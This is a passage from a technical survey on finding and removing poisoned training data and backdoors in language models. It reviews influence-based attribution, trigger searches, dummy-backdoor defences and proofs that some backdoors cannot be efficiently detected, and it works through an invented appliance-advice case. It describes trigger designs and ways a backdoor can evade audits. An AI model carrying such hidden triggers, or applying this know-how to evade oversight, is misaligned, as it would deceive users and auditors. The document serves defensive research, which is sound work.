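Payload queries work better for cleaning a dataset than for locating poison in it. Reddy and colleagues scored every example in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set, against a collection of unsafe responses and removed the top-scoring 20%. The GCG attack's success rate fell by up to 22% on models trained on the rest. The filter removes about 188,000 examples, including failed tool calls and arithmetic problems told as stories. It might also remove a backdoor's 250 poisoned examples, but without identifying them.

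### An influence method without a known trigger

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) proposes a method that is meant to work without knowing the trigger, the payload or the kind of attack. It calculates each training example's average influence on a set of test inputs, then reverses the meaning of the inputs, for instance by adding "Sorry, NOT", and calculates the influence again. A clean example's influence should change sign, because an example that supported the old answer works against the new one. A poisoned example's influence should be strong and stay the same, because the trigger forces the same answer either way.

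This reasoning assumes that the test inputs contain the trigger. If "James Bond" is in neither version of the input, it cannot keep the model's answer the same across both. Li's first experiment, which copied Wan and colleagues' attack on a small T5 model, did use triggered inputs. Li selected the 100 test inputs with the highest concentration of poison keywords, which requires knowing the keywords.

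Even with these inputs, a single transformation was nearly useless. It flagged 653 training examples, of which 23 (3.5%) were poisoned. Li also reports 3.5% precision, with 100% recall, on a set of 1,000 SST-2 film reviews. Since 3.3% of those reviews were poisoned, random selection would have been almost as precise. Finding all 33 poisoned reviews at 3.5% precision would mean flagging about 940, which doesn't match the counts of 653 flagged and 23 poisoned.

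Li then combined six transformations of three kinds, including swapping words for their opposites, paraphrasing and reordering clauses. One version flags the training examples whose scores vary most across the transformations. Another, called voting, flags those that look suspicious under several kinds of transformation.

| Method, on 1,000 SST-2 examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One transformation | 3.5% | 100% |
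| Variance over six transformations | 66% | 100% |
| Voting across kinds of transformation | 100% | 91% |

These would be excellent results for a method that started without a trigger, but Li does not describe the test inputs behind them. If those inputs were again full of poison keywords, the experiment shows only that attribution works with triggered queries, which was not in doubt. The variance figures correspond to 50 flagged examples, exactly 5% of the data, and a fixed cut-off like this would also flag 50 examples in a clean dataset of the same size. In a further test, Li trained the detection thresholds on two kinds of transformation and applied them to the third, with an average F1 of 86%. However, training a threshold normally requires examples already known to be poisoned. The paper also lists an accuracy of 95.0% for voting, but missing three of 33 poisoned examples and flagging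 no clean ones would give 99.7%.

The variance version also contradicts the original idea. Suppose a clean example scores +2 before a negation and −2 after it, while a poisoned example scores +5 both times. The poisoned score stays unchanged, as Li describes, but its variance is zero, so the method would flag the clean example. According to Li, different transformations interact with the trigger in different ways, which makes the poisoned scores inconsistent. The method may instead mainly find examples with large scores. If one example's scores are all ten times another's, their variance is a hundred times as large, whatever the pattern of signs.

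The backdoor may also have been weak. On selected test tasks, the T5 model was 56.53% accurate before fine-tuning and 56.52% afterwards, whether Li trained it on clean data, poisoned data or poisoned data with the detected examples removed. A backdoored model is normally about as accurate as a clean one, but the lack of change after fine-tuning suggests that the model learned little from any of the data. Across all 32 tasks, the poisoned model labelled 64.4% of texts as positive, only slightly more than the clean model's 62.1%. The gap was wider on a few tasks, such as a set of tweets where the figures were 68.6% and 57.7%. A weak backdoor would be consistent with Wan and colleagues' finding that smaller models were much harder to poison in this way.

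Another of Li's experiments is closer to a search without a trigger. Li put "James Bond" into 1% of the training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, replaced their solutions with "James Bond always wins," and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the result. The test inputs were the first 100 problems in the test set. Of the ten training examples whose scores were highest without changing, six were poisoned. Of the top 100, 15 were poisoned, compared with one expected by chance. These examples would also have been easy to spot by skimming the solutions. When Li removed the top 100 and retrained, the payload disappeared completely. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so roughly 60 poisoned ones should have remained. Since the backdoor disappeared with those still in place, it was probably fragile.

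Li had too little memory to run the full method on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and instead applied a simple cut-off to the influence scores. With 5% of the data poisoned, the cut-off caught all of the poison but had a precision of 5.9%, so it flagged about 85% of the dataset. An investigator has little reason to rely on the combined method until someone tests it on inputs known to be free of the trigger and with a payload that isn't obvious.

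### Suppressing a backdoor without finding its data

Several methods from 2026 aim to disable an unknown backdoor directly. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) plants a second backdoor that has the same payload as the suspected one but a trigger the defender knows, then fine-tunes the model to respond normally to that trigger. In a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, an unknown random string that switched off refusals succeeded 84% of the time before this treatment and 1% after it. The success rate fell from 93% to 7% for an unknown Shakespearean style and from 78% to 2% for an unknown sentence structure. The method also worked on triggers with several separate parts.

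The method works because backdoors with the same payload seem to share internal mechanisms. Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger changed the model's activations. In the middle and later layers, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 when the two triggers were of the same type, and 0.6 to 0.8 when one was a made-up word and the other was a style or sentence structure. Some of this similarity may come from the outputs being similar. The defender has to know the payload, since a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that switched off refusals.

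Before they planted the dummy, the Llama model with the random-string backdoor already complied with 33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", a word it had never seen as a trigger, compared with 5% without any trigger. An investigator who suspects this payload could try a few nonsense words, which may produce a weakly triggered query to use for tracing. The word had much less effect on models with a style or sentence-structure trigger, which complied with 5% to 9% of the requests containing it.

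*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests whether removing one backdoor also removes others with different payloads. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in each of several models, each triggered by three rare words, and trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of two that changed the text to capitals or lower case. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Training on clean text alone had no effect on any of them. Bouger and colleagues note that the model may partly have learned to ignore groups of three rare words, so backdoors triggered by a topic or style might not respond the same way.

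In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a similar defence that doesn't require knowing the trigger. They plant known backdoors in the compromised model, which draws the representations of the unknown backdoors towards those of the known ones. They then fine-tune the model to give normal outputs. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed within 0.5% of the original.

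These methods may be the best choice for someone who only wants a safer model. An investigator who uses them learns neither the trigger nor which examples carried it, and so cannot trace the poison to a contributor or check what else that contributor supplied. The poisoned examples also stay in the dataset and can plant the backdoor again in the next model trained on it. A treated model no longer shows the payload, so its outputs can't serve as triggered queries. The investigator should therefore keep an untouched copy of the weights first.

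It is also hard to know whether the treatment has worked. The researchers could measure the drop in attack success because they had planted the triggers themselves. Someone who didn't know the trigger would see the model behave normally on ordinary prompts both before and after the treatment.

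## Checking that a recovered query leads to the real poison

Each of these search methods can return a query that produces the payload but isn't a real trigger, and an attribution method will still rank the training data for that query. So the investigator has to test the query before relying on it, and then test the training examples it leads to. An invented case shows how the tests work.

A retailer fine-tunes a model on 20,000 customer-service conversations to advise customers about faulty household appliances. One contractor has poisoned 100 of the conversations so that when a customer mentions an old person, the model recommends a new appliance even if a cheap repair would do. The investigator doesn't know this. Red-teaming has produced one odd reply, and shortening the prompt has narrowed the cause to one sentence, "It's in my elderly mother's flat."

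### Testing the query

The investigator writes 50 new questions about faults that are cheap to repair, such as a loose dishwasher latch or a blocked dryer filter, and adds the sentence to each. The model recommends a replacement for 45 of them. If the sentence had worked only with dishwashers, the odd reply might have come from something the model had learned about dishwashers.

Without the sentence, the same questions produce one such recommendation. This rules out an ordinary fault, because a model that recommends replacements too readily would do so with or without the sentence. It also rules out a chance output, as long as the questions were not used in the search, because a search keeps the strings that did best and some of those did well by luck.

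A useless string is more likely to seem to work by chance when the payload is fairly common without the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured the payload rate on 100 prompts without the trigger, using poisoned models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing it from left to right. The rate was about zero in all settings except one, where the payload was compliance with harmful requests and the model complied 18% of the time. At that rate, a search that tried 10,000 useless strings on five prompts each would find about two that produced the payload on all five. On 50 new prompts, each of those strings would produce it about nine times.

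Next, the investigator gives the base model the 50 questions with the sentence added, and it recommends a replacement twice. So the sentence is not a jailbreak that works on any model, and mentioning an elderly person doesn't naturally lead to this advice. However, the base model may have recommended so few replacements only because it never learned to advise on appliances. A model fine-tuned on clean data for the same task is a better comparison, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* uses one when it reports how often its trigger works. An investigator might be able to train one on an older version of the dataset. Neither comparison helps if the poison is in the pretraining data, because the comparison model would have been trained on it too.

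This test is less convincing for a string found by optimisation. The search fits the string to the suspect model's weights, so the string may fail on another model simply because its weights differ. The investigator can check by running an equally long search on the clean model. If that search finds an equally effective string, the string found for the suspect model is little evidence of a backdoor. According to *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, none of the earlier trigger-inversion methods it reviews had been shown to find the true trigger, and the winning competition entry described earlier elicited almost every payload without finding the true trigger.

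The last test removes one element from the query. Without the word "elderly", the sentence triggers the payload on only 3 of the 50 questions, so mentioning a mother or a flat usually isn't enough. *Mudjacking* (2024) automates this step for models that turn an input into a list of numbers. It compares the lists for the misbehaving input and a reference input, scores each word by how much it contributes to the difference between the two lists, and takes the cluster of high-scoring words as the trigger.

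A backdoor may still exist if the payload survives every deletion. The models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly behaved normally when a prompt contained a near match to the trigger, but other models respond to fragments. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted the trigger "Current year: 2024" in a Llama 2 model to make it comply with harmful requests. The full trigger worked on 33 of 50 requests, and "2024" alone worked on 27. In a Qwen model, the trigger "BadMagic" worked 25 times and its last three letters only 3 times. When no deletion stops the payload, the investigator should add unrelated sentences of the same length instead. If those also work, the model is probably reacting to any added text.

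### Whether different strings lead to the same examples

The investigator's sentence doesn't have to appear in the training data. The poisoned conversations mention a grandfather, a care home or a woman of 86, so searching the data for "elderly" would miss most of them. Attribution helps here only if a query in the investigator's words leads to conversations that use different ones.

Several strings can activate one backdoor. The fuzzy triggers described earlier are one example, and *TIJO* (2023) gives others from models that answer questions about images. Its search recovered the planted word in 95% of cases when the trigger was text alone, and in 76% when it had to find a text and an image trigger together. Some of the wrong words it recovered were close to the planted word, such as "disease" for "diseases" or "horrifying" for "terrifying", while others had no obvious connection to it,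 such as "nasa" for "stool".

Li, Han and colleagues report the same for language models. They searched for three-token strings that made a model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. Most of the strings they found were gibberish unrelated to the planted triggers, yet they worked about as well. On Llama 2, the average attack success rate was 80% for the new strings and 82% for the originals. The rates are similar partly because the search kept only strings that achieved more than 90% of the original trigger's success rate. Some of the new strings may also force the behavior without using the backdoor.

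Nobody seems to have tested whether such a string leads attribution to the same training examples as the true trigger. The language-model studies described earlier all used queries that contained the true trigger. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Li, Han and colleagues, who almost switched off the roughly 0.1% of neurons that responded most unusually to their new strings. The average attack success rate fell from 65% to 2.9% for the new strings and 2.5% for the original triggers. If both kinds of string rely on the same neurons, their query gradients should also overlap. But the treatment may have damaged something that every jailbreak needs. Some of the backdoors were also made by editing the weights directly, so they had no poisoned examples to trace.

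Researchers could settle the question by planting a backdoor and comparing the rankings for the true trigger with those for recovered strings. An investigator without the true trigger can at least compare recovered strings with one another. Two random lists of 150 examples from a set of 20,000 would share about one example. Suppose the top 150 for the mother's flat share 105 examples with the top 150 for "I'm asking for my grandad, who's 90". This is far more than expected by chance, but the two queries also have the same payload, which could explain the overlap. To check, the investigator makes a third list by pairing the same replies with ordinary prompts. If it shares only 30 examples with each of the others, most of the overlap probably comes from the trigger.

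### Removing the traced examples

The investigator removes the 150 highest-ranked conversations and retrains the base model on the other 19,850. The sentence now works on 2 of the 50 questions, so attack success has fallen from 90% to 4%. For comparison, the investigator trains another model without 150 randomly chosen conversations, and the sentence still works on 44 questions, or 88%.

The random removal shows that retraining alone doesn't get rid of the backdoor. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) includes the same comparison for models that process images and text. On one set of questions about satellite and aerial images, removing the examples its method flagged cut attack success to 7%. In eight tests on two models, random removal never lowered attack success by more than about six percentage points.

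Random removal is a fairly easy comparison to beat, though. On average, 150 random conversations would include fewer than one poisoned conversation, and few would recommend a replacement. Removing any 150 conversations that recommend replacements might make the model less likely to recommend them. A stricter comparison would remove 150 such conversations from lower in the ranking.

The investigator should also repeat each retraining, since results vary between runs. Souly and colleagues report the median of five fine-tuning runs at each setting. Using more test questions also helps, because a backdoor that still worked 10% of the time would produce two or fewer successes in 50 questions about one time in nine. A result of 4% therefore does not show that the backdoor is completely gone.

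Some figures in this case are available only because the case is invented.

| Figure | Could a real investigator know it? |
|---|---|
| The sentence works on 45 of 50 questions, compared with 1 without it and 2 on the base model | Yes |
| The dataset contains 100 poisoned conversations | No |
| The top 150 contain 90 of them, so precision is 60% | No, though close inspection may give an estimate |
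| Recall is 90% | No, because it depends on the total |
| Removal cuts attack success from 90% to 4% | Yes, for the recovered sentence but not for the attacker's own wording |
| Random removal leaves it at 88% | Yes, with the same limit |

The fall in attack success can't replace the missing figures, because a backdoor can fail while some of its poisoned examples remain. Here the investigator removed 90 of the 100 poisoned conversations, and the ten left are too few to sustain the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that whether a backdoor works depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. If the contractor had planted 1,000 conversations and the investigator had removed 900, recall would also be 90%, but the remaining 100 would be as many as this attack started with, and the backdoor would probably survive.

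Disabling the attack by retraining doesn't show that most of the removed examples were poisoned. In one of Li, Li and colleagues' image tests, Δ-Influence flagged 125 poisoned images and about 4,200 clean ones, a precision of only 2.9%. Retraining without all the flagged images still disabled the attack.

A backdoor can even depend on clean examples, as it did in the number-list experiment by Clarke and colleagues. Removing the clean lists would have stopped the German answers but left all the poison in the dataset. An investigator who ran the reverse test, training a model on the poisoned lists alone, would have seen no German answers and might have cleared those lists.

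### FIT's removal loop

The investigator chose to remove 150 conversations, but the ranking doesn't show how many to remove. FIT, the screening framework by Hammoudeh and Lowd, uses the query to determine when to stop. It removes the training examples whose anomaly scores for the query are above a cut-off, then retrains the model. If the model still gives the attacker's output for the query, FIT computes new scores and repeats the process, with a lower cut-off if necessary. It stops as soon as the output changes. A high initial cut-off keeps more clean data but may require more rounds of retraining.

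This procedure stops only when it succeeds on the query, so it always succeeds there if it finishes. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this guarantee tautological. They also tested whether the procedure disables the trigger for other inputs, using their two backdoors. With one triggered recording as the query, attack success on all triggered recordings fell from 100% to 4.7%. For the image backdoor, it fell from 90.5% to 11.9%.

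The loop can also stop while much of the poison is still in the data. In the attack on single photographs, the loop had removed an average of 65% of the poisoned images when the query's label changed. When the attacker tried to make the poison look uninfluential, the average for one pair of classes was 17.5%. Each of these attacks had only one target, so the remaining poison had no other known use. Leftover poison is more of a concern in a backdoor attack, because the trigger can be added to any input.

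A language model needs a different stopping rule, because its replies can vary from run to run. The appliance model gives good advice 10% of the time even with the suspicious sentence in the prompt. A loop that checked a single reply could therefore stop after removing only a few conversations, or none. It would be safer to test all 50 questions after each round and stop when the payload is about as rare as it is without the sentence.

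Even this shows only that the recovered sentence has stopped working. In the invented case, the investigator reads the 150 conversations and notices that many mention old people, so they write 50 more questions with varied wording, about a retired neighbour or an aunt in sheltered housing. The original model recommends a replacement in response to 43 of them, and the retrained model in response to 3. This is better evidence that the backdoor is gone, because the query contained none of these wordings.

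Hammoudeh and Lowd also warn that an attacker could add examples designed to make the loop remove far too much data. They suggest having a person investigate if the loop exceeds a set limit, which could be on the number of examples removed or on how much the model's performance on other data changes.

### The cost of a false accusation

Sixty of the 150 conversations in the invented case are clean. Most of them recommend replacing an appliance for a good reason, such as a scorched plug or a discontinued part. Losing 60 conversations out of 20,000 will hardly affect the model, but larger errors can. When Li, Li and colleagues tested a patch trigger on Imagenette, the model retrained without the images flagged by plain influence scores was 68.7% accurate, compared with 79.7% when they used the more precise Δ-Influence.

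Innocent examples on the list do much more harm if the investigator uses it to decide whom to blame. With 60 innocent examples among the 150, someone who accused every contractor on the list would mostly be accusing honest people. At the precision of over 98% that Shan and colleagues achieved on images, a list of the same length would contain only two or three innocent examples.

Grouping the conversations by contractor helps. Suppose one contractor wrote 96 of the 150, including all 90 poisoned ones, and eleven others wrote the remaining 54. When the investigator removes only the 96 and retrains, the sentence works on 3 questions. When the investigator removes only the other 54 and retrains, it works on 45. Li, Li and colleagues used a similar test on Witches' Brew, the attack with hidden image patterns. Removing the 19.4% of the poison they had detected stopped the attack, but it still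 succeeded every time when they removed the other 80.6% instead.

In the invented case, this result rules out a major role in the backdoor for the eleven contractors and gives the investigator good reason to look more closely at the twelfth. It doesn't prove intent, because honest examples can be necessary for a backdoor, as the number lists show, and someone else may have used the contractor's account. The investigator still needs evidence that doesn't depend on influence scores, such as upload records or a technician's opinion on whether the appliances were worth repairing.

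### Several backdoors, and when to look for another query

A dataset may contain more than one backdoor, and a successful removal test for one doesn't show whether others remain. Clarke and colleagues trained a single model with five, each linking a different user name to a different language. Hammoudeh and Lowd's approach can handle several working strings. If the strings belong to one attack, the investigator can average their influence scores and keep removing data until all of them fail. Otherwise, the investigator should run the loop separately for each string.

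The investigator can test every string on every retrained model to see which ones trigger the same backdoor. Two strings probably share a backdoor if removing the examples traced from the first also disables the second. If the second still works on 45 of 50 questions, it probably has its own poisoned examples.

This comparison is most reliable when each model is retrained from scratch. Bouger and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one trigger can also suppress backdoors that have separate poisoned examples. Continuing to train the existing model on the remaining data takes less compute than full retraining, and Li, Li and colleagues found a method of this kind about as effective for removing image poison. But Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor by itself, so the model with random removals needs exactly the same further training.

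If the string works equally well on a clean model, an investigator should look for another query straight away. The decision is harder when the string passes all the tests but removing the traced examples does no better than removing random ones. The query may be poor, the attribution method may have failed, or the list may be too short. A longer list and a different attribution method are worth trying first, since both can use the same query. Tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that comparing activations is the better choice if the data may contain several backdoors.

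The investigator also needs a new query when the original string stops working but a variant still does. If questions about a grandfather still triggered the bad advice in the retrained appliance model, those replies would be the natural next queries. The investigator should compute their influence scores on the retrained model, because its gradients reflect only the poison that is still in the data.

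## What an unsuccessful search shows

An investigator may run every search described so far and find nothing. The more likely the searches were to find a backdoor if there was one, the stronger the evidence that the model is clean.

For red-teaming with sampled prompts, this chance is easy to calculate. If a share $p$ of the prompts would carry the trigger, then $N$ independent prompts include at least one triggered prompt with probability

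$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If $p$ were 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 prompts would miss the trigger only 5% of the time. An investigator who finds nothing in 3,000 prompts can therefore say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about 0.1%. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is roughly three divided by the number of prompts. In general, keeping the chance of a miss below $\eta$ takes about $\ln(1/\eta)/p$ prompts (Srivastava, 2026, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*). A 95% chance of finding a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million therefore takes about three million prompts.

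Such a rare trigger can still do harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. If a model answers a billion prompts a day, a trigger that appears in one in a million of them would come up about 1,000 times.

The bound also holds only for the kind of prompt sampled. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was tested where there was little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. Testing 3,000 cooking questions doesn't bound how often coding requests would set off a backdoor. If the investigator divides the 3,000 prompts equally among 30 kinds of task, each kind gets 100, and the bound for each rises to 3%. Near-copies also weaken the bound. If the prompts are all variants of 170 scenarios, and the trigger is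 something that every variant of a scenario shares, the effective sample size is 170 and the bound is 1.7%. For a fixed phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", $p$ is practically zero in any natural sample, so sampling is the wrong method.

A triggered prompt leads to a discovery only if the payload appears and the judge recognises it. If the payload appears on 90% of triggered prompts and the judge recognises half of those cases, only 45% of triggered prompts produce a hit. The bound from 3,000 prompts then rises from 0.1% to 0.22%, and the one-in-a-million trigger takes about 6.7 million prompts to find. Sampling several replies to each prompt helps if the payload is intermittent. If the judge always mistakes the payload for an ordinary error, neither more replies nor more prompts will help. The investigator should measure the judge's recognition rate on many known examples. With only 20 examples,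 a judge that recognises 10 could have a true rate as low as 30%.

### Searches that learn from earlier replies

Srivastava describes a case where a red-teamer who chooses each prompt in light of the previous replies does no better than random sampling. If the triggered inputs are a fraction $p$ of all inputs, scattered at random, and the model behaves normally on the rest, then $N$ prompts find the trigger with probability at most $Np$, however they are chosen. For 3,000 prompts and a one-in-a-million trigger, that is 0.3%. But many real poisoned models respond to fragments of the trigger or sometimes misfire without it, and an adaptive search can use those responses as clues.

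Jones and colleagues measure how likely each prompt is to produce a behaviour, which is informative even if the behaviour never appears. They extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. An investigator who suspects a particular payload could use this method to strengthen a null result. However, it assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that the highest probabilities rise smoothly as the sample grows. If the trigger raises the payload's probability from almost zero to almost one, a sample without the trigger would probably show no sign of the backdoor.

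### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Cryptography can hide a backdoor from any realistic amount of searching. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a contractor to train a loan classifier. The contractor keeps a secret key, and anyone who has it can get a loan approved by slightly changing the application.

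In the first construction, the contractor adds a check for a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the key holder can produce. A valid signature in the input changes the classifier's output. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm without the key can find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even by reading its code. An investigator might notice the signature check and detect the backdoor, but still couldn't produce a triggered query.

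Their second construction hides the backdoor's existence too. The contractor runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data but rigs its random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish the network from an honestly trained one, even given all its weights and training data. The proofs cover two types of network with one hidden layer of random, untrained weights. One proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and the other assumes the same of sparse principal component analysis, a problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

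*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to some deep networks with a fixed random first layer. The backdoored and clean networks are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell them apart. Someone with the key can find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. The paper also reports a weakness in the lattice-based construction from 2022. Someone without its key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides.

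In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the defender has the easier task of recognising a trigger when given one. The attacker chooses a function $f$, then receives a randomly chosen input $x^*$ as the trigger. The attacker replaces $f$ with a function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which. This resembles screening a log, where the investigator checks whether a given prompt contains a trigger.

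With unlimited computation, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

$$\max\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class of possible functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every combination of labels. The defender wins by repeatedly relearning the function from small samples of its own outputs and taking a majority vote on the suspicious input. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the samples rarely include an altered answer, so the vote gives the original one. For a large language model, the dimension is probably in the billions or more, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

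In the same game, if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. But no efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. This kind of obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. An attacker can use it to hide the trigger inside the scrambled program.

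### Why poisoning is harder to hide

All the negative results above assume an attacker who can do more than poison data. Khilar stresses this limit when discussing undetectable backdoors, and cites a reply by Kaneko (2026), *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, that covers attackers who can only poison data.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender cannot do efficiently |
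|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The finished model | Find a triggered input |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random numbers used in training | Tell the model from an honest one |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers for the first layer | Tell the model from an honest one, or find inputs that collide as closely |
| Christiano and colleagues, circuits | The function itself | Recognise a trigger when given one |
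| Kaneko | Only the labels of training examples | Nothing comparable, if the defender has enough labelled examples |

Kaneko uses the term "verifier" for the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. A poisoned dataset provides examples of this rule by pairing triggered inputs with the payload and all other inputs with normal outputs. If the trained model then responds correctly to new inputs, the training algorithm has learned the verifier. Anyone with the same number of labelled examples could run the same algorithm and learn it equally well. So an attacker cannot use poisoned data to install a verifier that is too hard to learn from examples.

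Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the poisoned models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86 to 94% accuracy. Defender models trained on the same number of labelled examples reached 85 to 93%. Under the hard rule, both the poisoned models and the defender models performed at chance on new lists, although the poisoned models had memorised most of their training examples.

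This does not solve the investigator's problem, because the labelled examples include triggered inputs, which the investigator lacks. Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining them is a separate problem. The reconstructed verifier also only tests whether a given input is a trigger, and an investigator who knows the payload can already do that by running the suspect model.

In one of Kaneko's experiments, the defender knew only the payload. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The defender used PICCOLO, the trigger search described earlier, to propose inputs, and used the poisoned model's replies as labels. With one or two strings, this worked as well as using true labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples. With nine, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did.

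An investigator who holds the training data has all the triggered inputs that taught the model, though they are unmarked. Finding them requires no secret key, so a failed search means the investigator didn't recognise the poison. Christiano and colleagues suggest something similar for models that learn by themselves to misbehave outside training. They say access to the training process and data may be enough to detect a trigger despite obfuscation, but they don't prove it.

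There are two important exceptions. First, Kaneko's proof covers only poison that works through labels, and only when the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues' number lists seem to fall outside the proof, because their backdoor fires on ordinary questions that look nothing like the training prompts. Second, the attacker may have controlled the training run. In the constructions with rigged random numbers, the data is clean, so attribution has no poison to find. Retraining from scratch with trustworthy random numbers would remove such a backdoor, but someone who started from another company's base model usually can't do that.

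### Triggers that each search leaves uncovered

For most investigations, ordinary gaps in coverage are probably a bigger problem than cryptography.

| Search | Triggers it can find | Triggers it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Screening logs | Anything in the recorded text | Triggers not yet used; conditions the log omits, such as earlier turns of the conversation |
| Optimising a string | Strings that produce a suspected payload | Writing style, topic, conversation history |
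| Extracting memorised text | Repeated strings that the model leaks | Styles and topics without repeated wording; strings too rare to leak |
| Reading tokens from the weights | Tokens that fine-tuning taught the model to detect | Styles; combinations of common words; triggers learned in pretraining |
| Red-teaming | Conditions that the auditors think of and can reproduce | Rare strings; real dates, permissions or stored memories that the test lacks |
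| Testing strings from the training data | Strings that recur in the data | Styles, topics, and triggers made of several separate parts |

Some trigger conditions are hard to reproduce in any test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that exhaustive behavioural testing is impossible because a trigger may depend on several turns, a tool permission, or a memory record that the test environment lacks. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) show in *You Are the Trigger* that the trigger for a speech model can be the speaker's identity, which a written transcript does not record.

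When a trigger has no fixed wording, the first examples are hard for an investigator to find, but the trigger isn't necessarily hard to learn once examples are available. Kaneko also tested published backdoors triggered by sentence structure, writing style and patterns of word choice. The poisoned models distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs with 79 to 90% accuracy, and the defenders did so with 80 to 88%.

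An unsuccessful search of the model also does not rule out poisoning elsewhere in the system. An AI agent can misbehave because of a poisoned document store, startup file or tool description, and none of the searches in the table covers those.

### Reporting a null result

A report of an unsuccessful search should state which searches the investigator ran, over which inputs, and for which payloads, because readers can't judge the search from "no backdoor found" alone. For a search over prompts, it should include the number of prompts, how the investigator chose them, and how often the judge recognises the payload. For a search of the training data, it should list which strings or groups of examples the investigator tested and which they left out.

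The report should also give the rate at which the same tools find backdoors planted as a test. To measure this, a colleague trains copies of the base model with known backdoors and mixes them with clean copies, and the investigator searches them all without knowing which are which. The clean copies are used to measure the rate of false alarms. The planted backdoors should use about as much poison as a real attacker might. The leak-based scanner's detection rate, for example, came from training sets that were half poisoned, so it is weak evidence of how well the scanner would work on a dataset with 100 poisoned conversations in 20,000.

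The investigator should fix the procedure before seeing any results, as Khilar did. Khilar also recorded in notebooks, in advance, what each possible outcome would mean, including outcomes that would refute the method. This stops an investigator from adjusting the tools until they find the planted backdoors.

Suppose the retailer in the earlier example audits a second model, which advises customers about furniture, and finds nothing. A colleague plants one backdoor in each of 20 copies of the model, ten triggered by a fixed phrase and ten by a topic. Each backdoor makes the model recommend buying a replacement the customer doesn't need.

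| Search | What it covered | Phrases found | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting memorised text | 510 outputs | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Testing strings from the training data | Strings in at least 50 examples | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Red-teaming | 3,000 prompts on 30 kinds of furniture problem | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| All three | | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The last row has to be counted directly rather than calculated from each search's results, because searches often miss the same backdoors. If their misses had been independent, the three searches together would have found about 64% of the topic triggers, but they found only half.

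These rates show how much the null result should change the investigator's mind. Suppose the investigator initially thought there was a 10% chance of a topic backdoor with this payload. If the tools find half of such backdoors and raise no false alarms, the chance after a null result is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9} \approx 5\%$$

With only ten planted topic backdoors, the true detection rate could be as low as 22%, in which case the chance that a topic backdoor is present despite an unsuccessful search would still be 8%. The evidence against a phrase trigger is stronger, but even detecting all ten planted phrase triggers is consistent with a true rate of 74%. The calibration provides no detection rate for a trigger that depends on conversation history or a payload that reveals customers' addresses.

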